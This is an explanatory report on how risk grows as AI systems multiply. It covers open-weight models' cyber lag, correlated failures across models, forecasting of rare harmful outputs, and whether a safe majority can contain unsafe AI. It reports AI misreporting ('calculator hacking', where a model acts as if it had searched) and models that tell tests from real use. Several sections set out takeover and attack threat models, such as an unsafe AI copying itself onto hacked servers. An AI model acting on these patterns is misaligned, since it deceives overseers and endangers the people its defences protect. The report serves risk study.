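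In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on both short and long tasks. On 70 narrow exercises, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

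GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI also considers this result weaker evidence than the narrow exercises, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Still, the model's lag differed between the two kinds of test, so no single number can describe how far behind it is.

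Another possible cause is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that these models lag by roughly four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Epoch AI also suspects this kind of tuning and warns that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low. A general index that draws heavily on public tests will tend to make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work.

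The security lag may also have been long because the leading systems had just improved quickly. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Over a longer period, the lag has shrunk. It was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

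### Stronger models that the public can't use

Public rankings leave out some of the most capable systems. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if enough public test results exist, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. The real frontier can therefore be further ahead than the rankings show.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself from start to finish. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues found that it also has strong cyber capabilities.

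Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but other evidence supports Anthropic's assessment. Stewart reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This shows that restricting a model kept a dangerous ability rare for months, not years, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at everything.

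Companies have new models for some time before they release them. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. The lag between the public releases is four months, but the company had the capability six months before anyone could download a model that matched it. During the two months of internal use, the model appears in no public ranking, although it may be the strongest in the world.

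### Who uses the chips

Rankings of models also don't show how many copies of each are running. An open-weight model that nobody uses counts as much in a ranking as one with a hundred million users. Estimates of who uses the world's AI chips come closer to measuring the population of running systems.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

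Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide if new chips take three months to install, which would put the five developers' share at 38%. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and their share was about half.

Much of this power doesn't run models for users. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If the other four did the same, which is only a guess, about 3 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the world's working AI chips, were running these companies' models for users. Those chips ran small models as well as frontier ones. The rest of the world's chips probably went to smaller developers, customers running open-weight models, and systems for other purposes, such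 as recommending videos or controlling robots.

The leading companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's example, if the top two companies start with 20% of the total and keep growing at that faster pace, they will have about 80% within five years. They may not sustain that pace, because their growth would come to depend on how fast the whole industry can build chips and data centres.

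Data on actual use conflict. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware. But Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that open models lead there in tokens but not in requests, so a few very long jobs can add more to the token count than many short ones. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* cites a tracker that gave Chinese laboratories 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December 2026, and an analysis that gave American models 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

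OpenRouter serves developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, while app downloads mostly reflect what ordinary users choose, so neither is a sample of the whole population. Both sources also group models by country or by whether their weights are public, not by capability, so a small closed chatbot is counted with the strongest closed agent.

The mix of frontier and weaker systems depends heavily on the price of running each model. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the chips shipped through 2027 could run an estimated 33 million to 171 million frontier agents or 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. If, for example, a fifth of those chips ran frontier agents and a tenth ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, there would be 7 million to 34 million frontier agents and 190 million DeepSeek agents.

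Frontier agents make up only 3% to 15% of this population. If each agent is instead weighted by the length of task it can handle, and frontier agents handle tasks 1.74 times as long, their share is 6% to 24%. But if a harm requires a skill that only frontier agents have, the other 190 million agents add nothing to the risk. The right weight for a frontier agent therefore depends on the harm, and the choice of weight can change their share more than uncertainty about the number of chips can.

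### Many mediocre systems before a very capable one

The researcher Lukas Finnveden has argued that many mediocre or specialised AI systems will exist before a very capable one does. The costs of AI support this view, since a company that can almost afford a very capable model can already run enormous numbers of weaker ones.

The claim that mediocre AI systems will outnumber very capable ones has held up well. Hundreds of weaker models surround the few at the frontier, and chips that could run a hundred million frontier agents could run many more agents that need less computing power. But experience with weaker systems may not prepare society for more capable ones, because the next model can differ sharply from the last, as the sudden jump in hacking ability in April 2026 shows. A very capable model also won't arrive as a single system, because its developer can run many copies from the start.

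The part about specialised systems has a more mixed record. They still use a lot of computing power, especially for recommending content and advertisements. But in some fields, general models are taking on work that once needed a specialised one. Stewart reports that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

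## How does risk grow as more systems are deployed?

The simplest way to model a growing population of AI systems is to give every system the same small chance of causing a disaster. Call that chance p, and suppose that one system's failure makes no other failure more or less likely. A single system stays safe with probability 1 − p, so all N systems stay safe with probability (1 − p)^N, just as the chance of throwing a die N times without a six is (5/6)^N. Therefore:

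chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each system independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the risk of at least one disaster is about 1% with ten systems, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. With 10,000 systems, a disaster is almost certain.

The chance of at least one disaster is close to N × p while it is small, but it levels off as N grows. The expected number of disasters is exactly N × p, so it keeps rising. The two are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The paper uses N × p as the chance of at least one harmful answer a day, which would make one certain. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some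 days will have more than one and others none.

### A thousand systems from ten models

The formula treats 1,000 systems as 1,000 separate chances of failure, but most AI systems are copies. Suppose the 1,000 systems are 100 copies each of ten separately trained models, and all copies of a model fail together. Then there are only ten separate chances of failure, and the risk is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

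| Make-up of the 1,000 systems | Chance that any are unsafe | Number unsafe if any are | Expected number unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different models | 63% | usually 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 10 models, 100 copies of each | 1% | almost always 100 | 1 |
| 1 model, 1,000 copies | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

Every row has the same expected number of unsafe systems, one. Copying a system makes failures rarer but larger. Similarly, an insurer that covers 1,000 houses on one street will pay out for floods less often than one that covers houses across the country, but when a flood does hit that street, the insurer may go bankrupt.

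The safest option depends on how many unsafe systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Using 1,000 different models is by far the most dangerous option if one is enough, but the safest if it takes 50 acting at once, because the chance that 50 of 1,000 independent systems fail is negligible. In that case, the risk is still 1% with the ten copied models and 0.1% with the single model.

The number of distinct models therefore matters as much as the number of instances. If a company goes from 1,000 systems to 10,000 by making more copies of the same ten models, the chance of a failure stays at 1%, but a failure means 1,000 unsafe systems instead of 100. If it instead runs 100 models with 100 copies each, a failure still means 100 unsafe systems, but the chance of a failure rises to 9.5%.

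Real copies share only some causes of failure. A flaw in the weights affects all of them, while a malicious user or a corrupted file may affect only one. Suppose that half of each system's one-in-a-thousand risk comes from flaws shared by all copies of its model and half from its own circumstances. The chance of at least one failure among the 1,000 systems is then about 40%. Even if nine-tenths of the risk is shared, the chance is about 10%, ten times the figure for perfect copies. A small independent risk accounts for most of this chance because there are 1,000 opportunities for an independent failure and only ten for a shared one, one for each model. Shared flaws still account for nearly all the chance that many systems fail together.

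Failures can also be correlated across generations of models. The essay *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if developers all build AI in much the same way, whether the first advanced system is aligned will largely determine whether later ones are. The risk from ten models released over five years would then be closer to the risk from one model than from ten independent ones. But later models can still be safer or more dangerous than the first, because developers can learn from a failure before they train the next model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further towards harmful ends.

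### How often real models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

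Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, and so did two with the same underlying architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, each of these similarities raised agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, buying from several suppliers will give less protection as models improve.

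Models with different names and developers can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, might cause this kind of hidden similarity. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that developers routinely train open models on the outputs of a few frontier models, and that this can pass on exploitable weaknesses. A population of fifty differently named models might therefore have far fewer than fifty independent chances of failure.

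Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from 20, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is error, but applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

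The agreement rate is an incomplete measure of risk because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet seldom fail on the same question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead counted every case in which at least one of the two models was wrong. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs. They also corrected for wrong answers that most models tend to give, and measured shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means the most possible.

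Tieman and Markou estimated how differently two models work by compressing their answers to open-ended questions with a file-compression program. Texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. On the separate test questions, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.17 for shared errors, and those with the least similar patterns scored 0.09. Choosing models with dissimilar patterns was associated with about half as much excess failure, though still more than chance. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect.

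Such scores depend on what counts as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral baseline, since the result changes with the statistical model of independence and with which AI systems and questions are included. For example, if some questions are hard for every system, a researcher can count the shared failures as correlation or subtract them as difficulty. Subtracting them would be a mistake when estimating the risk of a disaster, because an unusual situation that is too hard for every system would still make them all fail at once.

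Models' errors seem to be even more strongly correlated when they forecast world events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and leaked answers to some questions as causes. But part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who each give an election upset a 20% chance will make the same large error if it happens, even if they reasoned independently and well.

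Copies of one model are more alike than different models, but they are not identical in practice, because a language model picks each word partly at random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran four small open-weight models several times each on questions with two possible answers. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for runs of different models. They converted these into an effective number of independent forecasters:

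effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors. Ten copies of one model count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents whose errors are as correlated as those of different models count as 2.2. Adding copies hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.68 the effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1.5. In simulated betting markets, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether 5 or 40 copies took part.

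Part of the similarity came from training models to behave as people prefer, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. Training meant to improve a model's behavior can therefore also make the remaining failures of its copies more alike.

The effective number, 1.4, is not a valid substitute for N in the disaster formula. It describes how much accuracy improves when a group pools its answers, and a single rare failure has little effect on an average. The models also often got the test questions wrong, and errors made a third of the time may be correlated differently from errors made once in a million tries.

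Failing a software test is closer to a real accident than missing a quiz question is. In an experiment reported in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that this undermines any security process in which one model writes code, another defends it and a third looks for vulnerabilities.

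These experiments show that different models don't fail independently and that copies of the same model don't always fail together, so neither simple version of the formula holds. None of the experiments measured how often models cause serious harm together. The risk from 1,000 systems built from ten models lies somewhere between the 1% and the 63%, but nobody has measured where.

### Forecasting failures too rare for tests

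The formula also requires a value for p, but testing may miss rare failures. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of this result. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce a million harmful answers over a billion deployed queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query. Instead of recording whether one answer was harmful, they estimate the probability that the query produces a harmful answer, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular answer. A query that looks safe after one try may turn out to have a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance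 of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those will go in a larger deployment. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method has four steps:

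1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. For many kinds of data, these points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore have about a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

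Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

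Researchers also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Forecasts were much more accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, with an average error of about 15%.

These conditions were favourable because the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployments were at most a few thousand times larger than the tests. Popular models, by contrast, receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expected the line to extend that far but lacked the resources to check.

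A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), shows how the line can fail. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. A developer who tries a million prompts before release will probably miss all of these, but users who send ten billion will send about a hundred of them. If those prompts are of an entirely different kind from the rest, the scores of ordinary prompts provide no information about them, and no way of drawing the line will help.

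Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. They used only 44 test prompts for these forecasts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and an offensive first word is much less serious than a disaster. When they forecast the length of replies from 5,000 test conversations, the forecasts were too high on average. A developer therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

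The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. But in early runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved while the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the error by a factor of about three.

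Angell and colleagues carried out the first step of the method with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would take. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration to estimate how often the original model would give them. They also showed that trying each request once can miss many that sometimes produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply. When they made each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

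OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models would misbehave with the rates observed after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

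The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

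The simulation will usually miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Estimates of p are therefore fairly good for frequent, minor misbehaviour but poor for the rare, severe failures that matter most in the disaster formula.

### Why one value of p is not enough

Even a perfect measurement of p applies only to the test conditions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long replies, which waste computing power. The estimates varied widely with both the model and the set of prompts, so the researchers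 treat the probability as a property of the two together and warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

A model can also sometimes tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, p will be higher after release than before.

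The value of p also changes after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's lifetime than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. p also depends on the period it covers. If 1,000 independent systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% after one year and more than 99% after five. After the first failure, p can rise if agents lead one another into misbehaviour.

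Differences between systems in p, the chance of failing, can have little effect on the chance that at least one fails, provided the average stays the same. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 systems each have a 9% chance of failing and the rest each have a chance of one in 10,000, so that the average is still about one in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 65%, compared with 63% when every system has a one in 1,000 chance.

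Uncertainty about p has a much larger effect when all the systems share the same p. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new kind of system is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that each system has a 1% chance of failing. The average chance of failure per system is again one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 systems is 10% rather than 63%. If one fails, about nine more will probably fail too. In this case a company can learn a lot by starting small. If 500 systems run for the whole period without a failure, it becomes very unlikely that the systems have the 1% chance of failing. That result applies to later systems only if they do the same kind of work under the same conditions.

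The formula also treats all disasters as equally severe. Suppose that 1,000 chatbots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that costs $1,000, while a single agent that controls part of a power grid has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. The chance of at least one failure is 63% for the chatbots and 0.01% for the agent, but the chatbots' combined expected loss is only $1,000, while the agent's is $10,000.

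## Can a safe majority contain an unsafe minority?

When one of 1,000 AI systems becomes unsafe, users of the other 999 may be able to catch it or limit the damage. The formula for the chance of at least one disaster doesn't account for this, because it treats every failure as a disaster. If users can usually contain unsafe systems, a population can include some without much risk. But even a very large safe majority may not be enough if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending.

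### Matching whatever the minority does

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known argument for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that AI systems with harmful aims of their own control 1% of the world's resources. Humans control the other 99% and have equally good AI that does what they want. Christiano uses an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor to work out who ends up with what:

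1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources.
2. Let each group use its AI to gain influence as effectively as the unsafe AI does.
3. All 100 players are now in the same position, so each can expect to end up with the same share. Humans therefore keep 99%.

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption, named after a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses cannot have a plan that always wins. If such a plan existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

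If the unsafe AI's best plan is to found a profitable company, a safe AI that reasons equally well can find the same plan without stealing anything or spying on the unsafe AI, and can pay the profits to its own owners. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so in Christiano's argument they gather "flexible" influence, such as money, which they can put to many uses later. A real majority could do better than match the minority, because it could stop the minority from doing harm.

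The argument depends on shares of resources rather than numbers of systems. If 990 of 1,000 systems are safe but the ten unsafe ones run on 40% of the computing power, humans start with 60% of it rather than 99%. A flaw shared by every copy of a widely used model could suddenly make that large a share unsafe.

### Eleven ways to lose the lead

The argument works only if safe systems hold most of the resources, reason as well as the unsafe ones, and are willing to use the same methods. The players must also be competing for a prize that none of them can destroy. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

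| What could go wrong | Example | How much it worried Christiano in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build smart AI but can't align it | A smart AI that only wants paperclips is useless to anyone with other goals | The most important problem |
| Values change between generations | A 16th-century noble can't make later generations keep specific aims | Not much |
| Institutions pursue their own aims | A society ends up serving goals that are easy to measure | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
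| Humans are fragile | An AI that doesn't need people can threaten them with a plague | Protection is possible but unpleasant |
| Others can manipulate the humans in charge | Changing what a person wants also changes what that person's AI does | Isolation would work but cost a lot |
| Some values are easier to spread | A simple ideology wins more converts than a subtle one | More than human fragility |
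| Threats affect bargains | A 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Possibly a big deal |
| Reckless players take more risks | One side uses a technology that might cause extinction | Not a big deal |
| Simple aims make it easier to cooperate | Unsafe AIs form one efficient coalition while human groups stay divided | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulated civilisations complicate the goal | Part of a civilisation's influence may come through simulations of it | Strange, but no obvious failure |
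| People also care about the present | Humans spend most of their resources on living well | Probably small, but not certain |

The last row can change the result a great deal. If the unsafe AI puts its whole 1% into gaining influence while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI invests 1 unit for every 9.9 that humans do. It can then expect about 9% of the influence, nine times its original share.

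Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to serve as a starting point. Several readers doubted this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that humans with 99% of the resources, aligned AI and no infighting would probably keep their lead, but asked how they would get that share. If developers deploy AI they can't align, unsafe systems will probably end up with most of the resources. Shah thought a 99% share was more plausible if developers had mostly solved alignment and the unsafe systems came from accidents or malicious users.

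Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that the control that keeps an AI safe could also make it lose. In Dai's example, you play chess against a superhuman AI with an equally strong AI as your adviser. You can see your opponent getting the better position but can't work out how to respond, so your only hope is to give up control of the game and let your adviser choose every move. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had suggested that a safe AI could first get into a good position to influence the world and ask its user later what to do. But the user would still have to let the AI plan years ahead, including steps the user doesn't understand.

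Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Taylor's argument only applies to games in which one player's gain is another's loss. In the real world, a player can also destroy things that everyone values. A safe majority can match a rival that is making money, but it gains nothing by matching one that releases a virus, because releasing another virus wouldn't stop the first. The majority has to prevent such an attack or survive it.

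### When attacking is cheaper than defending

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) ask whether AI that follows its owners' intentions could stop another AI from taking over. They worry about what they call the many-to-one problem, in which a defender has to protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

Suppose a company's software has 100 security flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. If the attacker finds ten and the defender fixes 95, the attacker still has a 42% chance of getting in. But if the defender fixes all 100, the attacker gains nothing by searching further. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides spend little, but a defender with enough resources to find every flaw can keep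 them out. This helps a safe majority, because it has more resources, provided that the number of flaws is limited and attackers don't find new kinds.

An attacker may also have to avoid mistakes. To test open-weight models, AISI used a simulated attack on a company network that had 32 steps. If each step had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, 81% of attacks would set off at least one. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts, there would be an 88% chance that at least one finished unnoticed. Cheap AI agents make repeated attempts easy, although a defender who catches the first may be able to block the rest.

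The size of majority needed to contain a minority depends on the offence-defence balance, or how much effort defence costs compared with the attack it has to stop. Call this ratio r. If unsafe systems hold a share u of all resources and spend everything on attack, stopping them takes r × u. Safe systems hold 1 − u and spend a fraction f of it on defence, so they can contain the attack as long as f × (1 − u) is at least r × u. The largest unsafe share they can contain is therefore:

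u = f ÷ (f + r)

The table applies this formula to some invented ratios.

| Cost of defence compared with attack | Largest unsafe share if safe systems spend everything on defence | Largest unsafe share if they spend 1% on defence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 0.01% |

If defence takes ten times the resources of attack, a majority with 99% of AI capability must devote about a tenth of its resources to defence to contain the other 1%. People who agree that 99% of AI capability is in safe hands can therefore disagree about whether that is enough, because they make different assumptions about how much defence requires or how much the majority will devote to it. The calculation also treats defence as a common pool, whereas in practice a bank's spending on security does little to protect the hospital next door.

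### Defenders who must obey the law

Barten and Martin add that safe systems have to obey the law. An unsafe AI can copy itself onto every server it hacks and use stolen money to pay people to work for it. A safe AI can't do the same, because it belongs to a person or company that is liable for what it does. This breaks the strategy-stealing assumption, since a safe system may identify the winning strategy but be forbidden to use it.

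A defensive AI's legal powers depend on who operates it. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can legally do little outside them. A police force can usually act only after someone breaks a law, and only in its own territory. Armies and intelligence services can act abroad, but a foreign government may treat this as an act of war. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but the new powers might threaten citizens, and any flaw in the AI would become more dangerous.

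The law also gives defenders some advantages. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, which an AI in hiding can't easily get. Christiano thinks unscrupulous rivals would probably make the strategy-stealing assumption fail unless the majority agreed to crush them. The legal argument therefore depends on whether governments can act together before an unsafe system becomes too strong to stop.

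Safe systems might also leave unsafe ones with less income by doing most of the world's paid work. Barten and Martin doubt that this would be enough, because law-abiding systems can't compete for the income from theft and fraud. An AI may also need very little money to attempt a takeover.

Barten and Martin favour several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. They warn that this fails if an attacker can take over by winning in a single field, such as biological weapons. They call this the "single domain theorem". It is true almost by definition, and the dispute is over whether any such field exists. They rate biology as strongly favouring attackers, computer security as moderately favouring them, and physical defence as dependent on context. These ratings are weak evidence, since Barten and Martin call them speculative and don't base them on measurements.

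Steven Byrnes took up the same problem in a 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Seth Herd, who commented on Barten and Martin's post, recommended Byrnes's discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. An attacker wouldn't have to build these weapons, because people have already built thousands. Herd also expects Barten and Martin's defences to add only months or years of safety, since an AI far more intelligent than people could invent attacks that nobody had prepared for.

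### How much a head start is worth

So far, both sides have had the same technology. In practice, the most capable models usually appear first at a few large companies, and attackers get comparable ones months later. A simple timing model shows when this head start protects the defenders. It uses three quantities:

- attack time, the time an AI needs to prepare an attack once it is capable enough
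- defence time, the time an equally capable AI needs to prepare a defence
- lag, the time between the leader and the laggard reaching that capability.

If the laggard attacks, it wins when attack time + lag is less than defence time.

Suppose a safe AI reaches the necessary capability on 1 January and starts work on a defence. An unsafe AI reaches the same capability on 1 July and needs one month to prepare, so it attacks on 1 August. A defence that takes six months is ready a month before the attack, but one that takes nine months isn't ready until 1 October, and the attack succeeds.

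If the unsafe AI is the leader, the lag works against the defenders. The attack comes on 1 February, but the safe AI doesn't start work until July. The leader wins whenever the attack time is less than the defence time plus the lag, so in this example even an instant defence would come five months too late. A safe majority of laggards is therefore in a much worse position than a safe leader, however large the majority.

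The model doesn't include the size of the majority, which matters only if more defenders can shorten the defence time. Suppose a nine-month defence consists of three months to find and fix flaws and six months to get every organisation to install the fixes. Doubling the number of AI agents might halve the first stage and bring the total to seven and a half months, which is still too slow if the attack comes after seven. Four times as many agents would bring it to six and three-quarter months, just in time. But no number of agents could bring it below six months, because hospitals and companies are slow to update their computers.

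Companies can lengthen the lag by giving defenders access first. Trusted security teams had Claude Mythos Preview about five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out, so with an attack time of one month, they would have had six months to prepare. In the model, a finished defence works forever, but each new generation of AI can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to prepare again each time.

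### Cheap attacks on old weaknesses

Computer security provides the best real test of these arguments so far. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software in which AI agents search networks for weaknesses. Security testers designed it to check their clients' defences, and attackers run it using cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

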